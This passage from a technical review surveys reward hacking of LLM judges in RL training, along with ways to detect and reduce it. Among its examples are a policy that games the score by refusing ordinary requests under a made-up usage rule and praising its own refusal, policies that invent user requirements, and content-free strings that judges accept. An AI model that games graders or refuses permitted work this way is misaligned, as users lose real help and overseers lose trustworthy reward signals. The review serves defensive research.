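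A small policy that doesn't hack is weaker evidence about larger ones. A developer who tested the flawed programming rewards on the 1.5B policy would have seen little hacking, then much more after switching to a 7B one. Small runs are also a poor guide to how much quality a larger policy will lose, because the drops in quality were irregular in the runs by Yang and colleagues.

The comparisons above with prompted judges all use Qwen policies and go no higher than 32 billion parameters, so extrapolating to the largest commercial models would be speculative. Gao and colleagues warn that the pattern they found may not hold once models are capable of deliberately manipulating the reward, which they didn't think their models were.

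The simulator that Deng and colleagues built for programming tasks suggests a more careful way to use small runs. It uses runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy to learn how rewarded answers change later behaviour, but takes the starting behaviour from the larger, 4-billion-parameter policy. The researchers measured that starting behaviour by sampling 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about a million in total, from the larger policy before training. Ten runs of the small policy took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with 49 for each run of the larger one.

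The average error of 11.3% in the predicted onset makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is. One of the eight recipes had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never took over before the runs ended. The average for the other seven is 12.9%, which is still accurate enough to help a developer choose between recipes. But the simulator tracks only three kinds of answer (correct, hacking and other), and an answer counts as hacking only if the researchers' detector flags it. The simulator therefore can't predict a new exploit that only the larger policy can find.

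## Does a stronger judge prevent it?

In the studies that compare judges, a stronger judge usually delays or reduces reward hacking but does not prevent it. A judge may be stronger because it has more parameters, writes out its reasoning before each verdict, or agrees more often with a frontier model. These advantages don't always occur together, and they affect training differently.

### Larger judges without reasoning

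The most controlled comparison comes from Liu and colleagues, who fine-tuned their judges instead of merely prompting them. Their gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rated answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate those ratings, using about 164,000 examples. The judges were therefore all trained to the same standard, unlike a set of off-the-shelf models.

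The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each trained for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded its answers to 1,000 test instructions during training. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the training judge gave to each. If the training judge gave a 60% probability to a rating of 7 and 40% to 9, the answer earned 7.8.

When the judges gave a rating without reasoning first, every policy ended up hacking its judge, whatever the judge's size. Most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the training judge while their gold scores fell. A larger judge generally delayed this decline and let gold scores peak higher, so it would help a developer who knew when to stop training. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, and the policy hacked the judge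 every time.

### Judges that reason first

Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges in two stages. In the first, called distillation, the judge learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its rating. The second stage used reinforcement learning with the reward

r = 1 − (predicted rating − gold rating)² / 81

so a judge that was off by three points earned 0.89. This stage mainly taught the judge to finish its output properly. After distillation alone, 5% to 10% of its outputs were malformed, and the second stage cut that to less than 1%.

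With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. These runs were a success by the usual test, which is whether the judge's score and the gold score diverge.

Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that all of them were useless in the same way. The model refused the request, cited a made-up usage rule that forbade it, and added an assessment praising the refusal. When asked for a short essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that the rules did not allow it to write essays. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real and rated the refusal highly.

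The judge's prompt already contained a warning about answers written to obtain a high score, along with an instruction to rate them very low. Liu and colleagues changed the prompt's format and content and added rules against this particular scheme, but the gold judge still missed it. (Su saw no more hacking after switching to a shorter prompt, though that was a different task and the evidence was weak.)

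The scheme also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts, about the same as DeepSeek-R1 and above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A version of Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 36.4%. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did worse than the Llama one, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the starting models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so this result doesn't show whether the scheme would work as well on another developer's judge.

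A judge that compares two answers side by side did no better. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded each answer by the share of other answers in its group that it beat. Training this way took about six times as long. With a reasoning judge of this kind, the Llama policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. One of its tricks was to make up extra requirements that its own answer met and add them to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own and marked down the other answer for ignoring them.

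### What made the reasoning judges different

Liu and colleagues varied the recipe to find out which part kept the gold scores high. The table shows how well each fine-tuned judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement) and what happened when policies trained against that fine-tuned judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Outcome in training |
|---|---|---|
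| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better gold scores, but lower than with high effort |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | High gold scores |
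| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | High gold scores |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge was a poor predictor of whether policies would hack it. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet policies hacked the larger judge, while those trained against the smaller one earned high gold scores. Agreement was measured on answers that various models had written before this training, so it couldn't show how a judge would treat an invented usage policy.

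Distillation made the biggest difference relative to its apparent effect on agreement. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement fell by less than one point, but policies trained against that judge scored well only with that judge. Longer reasoning also helped. The low-, medium- and high-effort judges wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning per answer, respectively. Rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for each instruction raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 42 to 61, but policies still hacked the fine-tuned version that used them.

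Another possible explanation for the high gold scores is that the two judges were similar, in which case the scores are little evidence that the answers were good. A judge that has copied the gold judge's reasoning has probably copied some of its blind spots, so an argument that earns a high score from one is likely to earn a high score from the other. A judge trained only on the ratings may reach similar verdicts by other means, so an exploit that works on it need not work on the gold judge. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits both the role of distillation and what the Llama policy wrote.

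Reasoning alone did not stop gold scores from falling when the training judge was very small. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold scores peaked higher and fell less than with its counterpart without reasoning.

Only one of these experiments used a prompted judge. Liu and colleagues trained policies against Qwen3-4B, with reasoning but without fine-tuning. Its ratings rose quickly, while the gold judge's ratings improved little. The refusals therefore come from judges that had been trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and an ordinary prompted judge may fail in simpler ways.

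### A strong prompted judge

Mahmoud and colleagues used prompted judges and changed only the judge between runs. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with their panel of frontier models on about 92% of verdicts in both medicine and science, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, greatly reduced exploitation. The exploitation rate (the false share of new credit) stayed between 15% and 21% in the medical run and between 19% and 28% in the science run, with no upward trend. Under GPT-4o-mini, it had climbed to 65% and 75%, respectively. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits over the main runs. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B rose from 21.4% to 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini had fallen back to 27.7% by then.

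Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it, but the remaining 15% to 21% may not be exploitation. Suppose a judge makes random errors and accepts 5% of 1,000 unmet criteria at each check. Almost all of those 50 errors will be new each time, because the judge rarely makes the same one twice in a row. If the policy also genuinely meets 200 more criteria, about 19% of the new credit is false, even though the policy has not learned to exploit the judge. Such errors would produce a flat rate, whereas a policy learning to exploit the judge should push the rate up.

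Some of the disputed verdicts may also be the panel's mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 on macro-F1 against human experts' labels in both fields, no worse than the panel members. A stronger judge might therefore be little better, at least at applying a rubric.

### Judge error and rubric omission

The medical policy nevertheless got worse in ways that its judge did not register. The same three frontier models that preferred its answers with the rubric preferred the untrained model's without it, so the reversal can't be due to a lack of ability. The difference between a judge's score and real quality has two parts:

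judge's score − quality = (judge's score − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − quality)

A perfect judge would reduce the first bracket, judge error, to zero but leave the second, rubric omission, untouched.

Under the original sprained-ankle rubric, an answer that covers only rest and ice earns 0.60. If it also explains bandaging correctly but wrongly recommends heat, even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly has to give it 0.80. Training then favours the answer with the bad advice.

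The scores by type of criterion are consistent with this. During the run with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of available credit earned for safety disclaimers rose from 26% to 60%, the largest gain of any type. The share for specific factual statements, which held about half of the rubric's weight, rose only from 21% to 34%. The share for criteria that forbid something, such as inventing eligibility rules, fell from 59% to 53%. A disclaimer is easy to add to almost any medical answer, and a judge is usually right to credit it.

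Training against the stronger judge instead of GPT-4o-mini reduced the decline in overall quality, as rated without the rubric, by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. So some of the decline in the GPT-4o-mini runs came from judge error. But even in science, where the trained policy came closest to its starting model, it won only 37.6% of the comparisons between the two.

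On HealthBench questions, the medical policy's answers lost only 0.24 points of overall quality on the seven-point scale, compared with about one point on questions like those used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder effects on HealthBench to its rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, compared with 8.6% in the training rubrics. The rubrics can't explain the smaller loss of quality, because the judges who rated quality didn't see any rubric and the policy never trained on HealthBench's. The smaller loss more likely comes from the questions themselves. The policy's answers grew 1.7-fold on HealthBench, compared with 2.8-fold on the training-like questions, so they had less room for padding and errors.

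An incomplete rubric isn't always this harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which removing criteria lowered the trained policy's score only gradually, while reversing their meaning cut it from 23.4 to 2.9. An omission is probably most harmful when the policy can earn credit by doing what the rubric fails to penalize, such as adding a factual claim that may be false.

### Evidence that a cheap judge is good enough

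Plesner and colleagues are more optimistic, and they tested many more judges. They screened 52 models by comparing their verdicts with Claude Opus 4.6's and picked 12 training judges with a wide range of ability and cost. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and the 8-billion-parameter policy also on legal and financial questions from PRBench. The experiments used more than 11,000 GPU-hours. Three gold judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) graded the results, using the same kind of rubrics as the training judges.

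The table shows how often each training judge agreed with the gold judges, and how the 8-billion-parameter policy scored after training with that judge. The scores cover hard and easier questions together, and a dash marks a combination without a completed run.

| Training judge | Agreement, medicine (%) | Policy's score, medicine | Agreement, finance (%) | Policy's score, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
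| Gemma 4 31B | 86 | 0.42 | 91 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84 | 0.37 | 86 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83 | 0.43 | 90 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82 | 0.44 | 88 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78 | 0.45 | 89 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 77 | 0.42 | 83 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Ministral 14B | 73 | 0.41 | – | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 67 | 0.39 | 81 | 0.45 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 66 | 0.38 | – | – |
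| LFM2-24B | 49 | 0.34 | 67 | 0.34 |
| None (untrained policy) | – | 0.33 | – | 0.23 |

Judges that agreed more with the gold judges did not reliably produce better policies. In medicine, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the gold judges on 84% of verdicts and Mistral Small 4 on 66%, yet the policies trained against them scored almost the same. In finance, GPT-OSS-120B was one of the most accurate judges, but its policy did worse than policies trained against much weaker judges. The length limit may have hurt that run, since it cut off nearly all of the policy's answers.

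Very weak judges did do harm, as LFM2-24B had to the two smaller medical policies. So did Qwen3-8B, despite its respectable agreement.

Part of the disorder in the table is measurement error. Plesner and colleagues estimated medical agreement from 454 criteria, so each percentage has a standard error of about two points, or more if the verdicts on one answer tend to be right or wrong together. Each policy's score comes from a single run. Gaps of a few points in either column are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

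How well agreement predicts the outcome also depends on which runs are included. When Plesner and colleagues left out the runs judged by Qwen3-8B, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores attributable to the choice of judge. For the 8-billion-parameter policy alone, with Qwen3-8B's run included, no measure of agreement accounted for more than about a tenth. Qwen3-8B had respectable agreement but disastrous results, which was probably enough to weaken the relationship.

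We would expect the link to be loose because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If a judge wrongly accepts a criterion for all eight answers, its eight errors are harmless, but a judge that makes only one error might reverse the order of the best two answers.

A 100-step run on HealthBench requires about 96,000 graded answers. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, grading them costs roughly $43 with Gemma 4 26B and $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 as a gold judge. Most of the difference comes from the price per token, though the gold judges also graded one criterion per call and reasoned for longer. On average, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge for each setting. Policies trained with the cheapest judge that had at least 80% agreement came within three points of the best.

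Those averages somewhat overstate how well the cheap judges do. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well the policies trained with it did. The cheapest-judge rule lost six points on the mixed medical questions, where it captured less than half of the available improvement. The best judge in each setting was the best of only 12, because the three gold judges were too expensive to train with. A policy trained with one of them might have scored higher.

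Other studies suggest that accuracy matters more when the judge checks answers. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They also cover earlier work on programming by Plesner and two colleagues, in which the policy's best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

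### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Plesner and colleagues measured how well a policy scored on a rubric after a fairly short run. Their results would reveal many of the training judges' errors, but not what the rubrics left out. By this standard, the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-OSS-120B would have counted as a success, because it gained ten points on HealthBench.

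The length of the runs also matters. Plesner and colleagues measured their medical policies after about 100 steps and their legal and financial ones after about 50. At step 100, the policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B were only 1.2 points apart on HealthBench, which is close to the gaps that Plesner and colleagues report. At step 450 they were 3.9 points apart. The two studies used different settings, so their steps aren't equivalent, but a comparison at step 100 would have made GPT-4o-mini look almost as good a judge as GPT-OSS-120B. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the sharp rise in gold scores that accompanied the invented policies came even later.

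All three studies give reason to doubt that a judge's agreement scores before training predict how well it will work during training. Plesner and colleagues conclude that a developer doesn't need the most accurate judge. Liu and colleagues' results are less reassuring, because judges with excellent agreement failed once policies had trained against them for long enough. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that judges used to catch cheating had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to hold up better during it.

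A stronger training judge can also make the remaining hacking harder to notice. GPT-4o-mini's errors stood out because the panel did not share them. As the training judge becomes more like the gold judge, through distillation or because both are good, both judges make a larger share of the remaining errors that the policy can exploit, so comparing their scores reveals less of the hacking.

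## How can it be detected and reduced?

A developer can test the judge before training, compare its scores with an independent measure during training, and change the reward so that exploits earn less. Published reward changes reduce hacking on open-ended tasks but don't stop it, so a developer who adopts one still needs the first two checks.

### Before training

The easiest test is to give the judge empty answers, such as a blank, a full stop or a phrase that normally opens a solution, and count how many it accepts. The highest acceptance rate for any single string matters more than the average, since a policy needs only one string that works. The ten strings Zhao and colleagues used are a reasonable start, but others exist. The researchers also searched automatically for phrases close in meaning to the known strings, and GPT-4o accepted one of these, "mental process", on 16.1% of GSM8K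 problems.

The test should also include ordinary answers, because a judge can reject content-free strings and still grade ordinary answers badly. Among Qwen2.5 judges with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest accepted the fewest content-free strings, but its agreement with human graders was only 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted few of these strings and agreed well with human graders. The models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more of them.

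Leaving the question out of the prompt may be enough to fix an answer-checking judge that fails the test. Doing so helped on GSM8K and MATH, and it cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 54.0% to zero on AIME competition problems and from 51.4% to 4.9% on a mixed set of factual and common-sense questions. Zhao and colleagues recommend it for mathematics but warn that judges often need the question in other fields. It doesn't always work, since several judges still accepted empty phrases under Lyu and colleagues' prompt.

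Useful answers for testing a rubric judge include a blank page, an outline that names every topic without discussing it, and a page of claims that the answer meets all requirements. Judges in the runs described earlier gave full marks to answers like the last two. Another test is to pad a good answer to twice its length, which shouldn't raise its score.

The developer should then sample a few thousand answers from the untrained policy and count how often the same patterns appear. These counts and the judge's acceptance rates together give each pattern's exposure, which predicted the first exploit in Lyu and colleagues' runs. The count is worth repeating after any fine-tuning, which can introduce exploits by accident, as it did in the number-puzzle experiment.

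### Scoring with a gold judge

The most direct way to detect reward hacking during training is to run a gold judge at regular intervals. Running 30 checks of 1,000 answers each, as in the medical run by Yang and colleagues, would cost about $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the token counts assumed earlier for a grading call.

The developer can keep the checkpoint with the best gold score. A single low score is a poor reason to stop training, because small changes may be due to chance.

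The developer also needs to compare answers without the rubric, to detect what the rubric leaves out. When Mahmoud and colleagues did this, they showed the panel each pair of answers in both orders to cancel any preference for position. For the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel's majority verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on only 27.8% of the questions. A developer could run the comparison without the rubric less often, perhaps only on release candidates.

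### Matching against known answers

A developer can add some questions with known answers and compare the judge's acceptance rate with the share of answers that a program finds correct, as Zhou did with arithmetic. The program's result does not depend on how persuasively an answer is written.

Rule-based checkers also make many mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that on VerifyBench, a set of human-labeled answers, the checker math-verify was right about 67% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-4o. On a harder version, math-verify scored 76% and GPT-4o 84%. The benchmark includes multiple-choice and text answers as well as numbers and formulas, so the scores don't reflect mathematical matching alone.

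A checker that always misses the same share of correct answers still shows the trend. It becomes misleading if the policy changes its format during training, such as by no longer putting answers in a box. A person should read some of the rejected answers to rule this out. The method also covers only part of an open-ended task, so a policy could answer every factual question correctly and still pad its medical advice.

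### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues developed a check that uses the policy's log-probabilities and needs neither a gold judge nor known answers. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The logarithm of that probability is zero if the token is certain and more negative the less likely the token is.

At each check, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated the average log-probability per token of these answers twice, using the same policy. The first calculation included the rubric in the policy's instructions, and the second included only the question. The self-internalization gap is

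gap = (log-probability without the rubric) − (log-probability with the rubric)

averaged over all the answers. It is normally negative, because the answers are more natural for a policy that can see the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without being shown the criteria.

The sprained-ankle rubric shows why this might track real progress. Suppose a policy follows "apply ice" with a time limit 80% of the time when it sees the criterion about ice, but only 5% of the time without the rubric. The difference in log-probability is ln 0.05 − ln 0.80, or −2.8. If training raises the 5% to 40%, the difference shrinks to −0.7. If the policy instead learns to add vague remarks that a lenient judge accepts, the probability without the rubric can stay at 5%, which leaves the difference at −2.8.

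In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward over training was between 0.91 and 0.97. High correlations are common between two curves that rise quickly and then level off, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training and then levelled off or widened. With GPT-OSS-120B, it kept closing until the end. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising until the end or close to it.

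A developer can therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. The table shows how well this worked for policies of three sizes that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Policy | Panel's score peaks (step) | Gap closest to zero (step) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 250 | 250 |
| 14B | 200 | 200 |
| 32B | 400 | 325 |

Stopping where the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The benefit was small because the panel's curves were nearly flat after their peaks. Nobody has tested the gap on a run with a steep fall like the one Yang and colleagues observed in science.

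The gap could also shrink if the answers written with the rubric got worse until they resembled the ordinary ones. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with the weak judge. The panel's scores for the answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, so their quality held fairly steady. Longer answers don't explain the result either, since the gap stopped closing in the runs where answers grew most.

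A more serious limit is that the gap measures progress towards the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept improving while judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained model, so a developer who relied on the gap would have kept training.

### An agent that reads the training logs

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that uses the records any training run produces to find when hacking begins. The agent receives the step number, the question, the rubric, the policy's answer and the training score, but not the clean score or the name of the bias the researchers added.

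The agent can read answers from any training step, count words and patterns, run its own Python code and keep a list of hypotheses. In successful searches, it compared answers from early, middle and late in training and picked out a suspicious habit. It then measured how common the habit was at several steps, found the interval in which it rose, and examined that interval more closely. The agent reports an onset step with supporting evidence, or raises no alert if no hypothesis holds up. A person could follow the same procedure by hand.

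The table compares the Qwen3.5-plus agent's estimates with the reference onsets in the six hacked runs. The ranges come from the 12 pairs of thresholds described earlier.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical | Set phrase | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Instructions | Set word | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
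| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The agent's estimates of onset were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the fixed format, which spread so gradually that its onset is hard to define. Four estimates fell within the reference range, and the other two were five and six steps early. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had an average error of 33 steps with the same model, so the specialized procedure probably helped. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps missed three of the six runs. The agent used about 1.7 million tokens per run, which cost roughly five cents.

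The agent was better at identifying when the behavior changed than at identifying how. In the medical run that rewarded the phrase "feel free", it cited the phrase as evidence but reported growing length as the mechanism. A developer who acted on that diagnosis might have added a length penalty and left the reward for the phrase in place.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent only on runs in which hacking had occurred, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. This omission matters because ordinary training also changes a policy's style, and an agent that looks for suspicious trends may find one in every run. They could have started by testing it on the two runs in which the policy never exploited the added bias.

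The agent also had complete logs, including late answers in which the habit was obvious. At step 132 of a live run, it would have had only the first faint signs. Its accuracy is therefore better evidence that it can diagnose a finished run, which is useful for choosing a checkpoint, than that it can raise an alarm in time. Each test run also had only one added bias, while an ordinary judge may have many.

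### Training the judge on truncated answers

Developers who can fine-tune their judge can teach it to reject empty answers. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers from an earlier project. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. A typical sentence was a statement that solving the problem would require finding two sets and their intersection. The researchers made sure none of the ten test strings appeared among these examples, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000.

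| Judge | Average acceptance of the ten strings (%) | Highest single rate (%) | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| 7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
| 7B, with truncated answers added | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| 32B, with truncated answers added | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.87 |

The truncated answers brought acceptance of the ten strings close to zero without making the judge noticeably worse on normal answers, but ordinary training in grading had already removed most of the problem. The labels for that training came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted the strings 66.8% of the time, so a judge can accept them less often than the model that labeled its training data.

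These results cover blanks, punctuation and opening phrases, but not gibberish, a lone brace or a fake instruction to the grader. Other fine-tuned judges have readily accepted some of those untested inputs. The method also needs examples that are certainly wrong. The first sentence of a maths solution is a safe choice, but half of a medical answer may deserve half the credit. Blind solving avoids this problem for tasks with a short final answer.

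### Why a KL penalty isn't enough

KL penalties failed to prevent reward hacking in three studies. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, and the policy hacked a fine-tuned judge at all of them. Mahmoud and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used small penalties, and hacking still occurred.

The penalty works best against strings that the starting model would almost never write, such as stray brackets. A reassuring closing remark or a vague paragraph is ordinary text for a chatbot, so a penalty strong enough to prevent it might also prevent most of the learning.

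### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues proposed varying the rubric without changing the judge. At every training step, the program drops a random share of each question's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The judge still grades all the criteria in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls. This makes shortcuts less reliable because, for example, a tidy summary that satisfies "well organized" earns no extra reward in the steps where that criterion is missing.

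All the answers in a GRPO group must be scored on the same criteria. Suppose two identical answers to the ankle question recommend only rest. If the program drops the ice criterion for the first, that answer gets 3 of the remaining 7 points, or 0.43. If the program drops the rest criterion for the second, that answer gets 0. GRPO would then encourage the first answer and discourage the second, even though they are identical. Yang and colleagues therefore draw one set of criteria per group and change it only at the next step.

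Their analysis shows that dropout doesn't change which answers lead on average, before GRPO divides by the group's spread. It adds noise, most of all for an answer whose lead depends on one criterion. An answer that leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion has the same total lead under the full rubric as one that leads by 1 point on each of four. When each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the first lead disappears half the time and the second only once in 16. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

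The table gives the gold judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600, with the highest score of the run without dropout for comparison.

| Questions | Policy | Highest score, no dropout (%) | Late score, no dropout (%) | Late score, 30% dropped (%) | Late score, 50% dropped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
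| Science | 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The medical gain is uncertain because it comes from the 4B policy with half of the criteria dropped, and the other run with that setting did no better than training without dropout. The science gains are larger and appear at all three model sizes, though each comes from a single run.

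Dropout also leaves much of the decline in place. In the 8B science runs, the gold score fell 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria dropped, and 16.4 points with 50% dropped. Every late score in the table is below the highest score the same policy reached without dropout. A developer with a gold judge would therefore have gained more by training without dropout and stopping at the peak gold score. Dropout is more useful to someone who has no such judge or doesn't know how long to train.

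Two results suggest that dropout does more than delay the same decline. The 8B policies kept their advantage when Yang and colleagues extended training to two passes through the data. The dropout runs also had better gold scores at the same level of false credit. In medicine, when the training judge was wrongly accepting 40% of the criteria, the gold score was 31.3% with dropout and 28.5% without.

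The share of criteria dropped had only a small effect. On medical questions with the 8B policy, every setting from 20% to 50% did slightly better than dropping none, while 60% did slightly worse, perhaps because too few criteria remained to describe a good answer. The researchers also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. It scored 1.2 points below ordinary training, possibly because those are the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

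Rubrics often contain the same requirement more than once, which weakens dropout. In one medical rubric, several differently worded criteria covered the typical age range of an elbow injury. If three criteria share a requirement and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It raised late gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain again depends on which of two runs is used in the comparison, and averaging both runs of each kind reduces it to about 0.9.

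### Fixes that move the problem

After a fix removes one exploit, the policy may find another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) names this problem in its title. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning exploit in two of their runs, another soon took its place. In the dialogue experiment, the policy found other hacks after they added a length term. The medical search policy went from giving very short answers to avoiding searches, and then to using foreign languages.

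It is therefore only weak evidence that a fix has worked if the targeted habit disappears. The developer also needs a measure that the fix doesn't directly affect, such as having a gold judge compare answers without the rubric, and should read some high-scoring answers to look for new habits.

### A short checklist

| When | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Test the judge with several kinds of empty answer, using the final prompt | Zhao and colleagues: one judge's acceptance ranged from near zero to 57.7% |
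| Before training | Count the same patterns in the policy's own answers | Lyu and colleagues: exposure identified the first exploit in all 12 exploited main runs |
| Every 20 to 25 steps | Score separate questions with a gold judge and keep the best checkpoint | Yang and colleagues: the 8B science policy lost over 20 points after its peak |
| Every 20 to 25 steps, without a gold judge | Track the self-internalization gap | Mahmoud and colleagues: stopping by it cost at most 0.13 points in three medical runs |
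| When the reward uses a rubric | Drop 30% to 50% of the criteria, with one selection per group | Yang and colleagues: up to 7 points better late in training, with a decline remaining |
| Before release | Compare the policy with its starting model without the rubric | Mahmoud and colleagues: judges preferred the starting model on 78.4% of medical questions |
| After any fix | Repeat the tests and look for a new exploit | Lyu and colleagues: a replacement took over within 20 steps of the original's onset |
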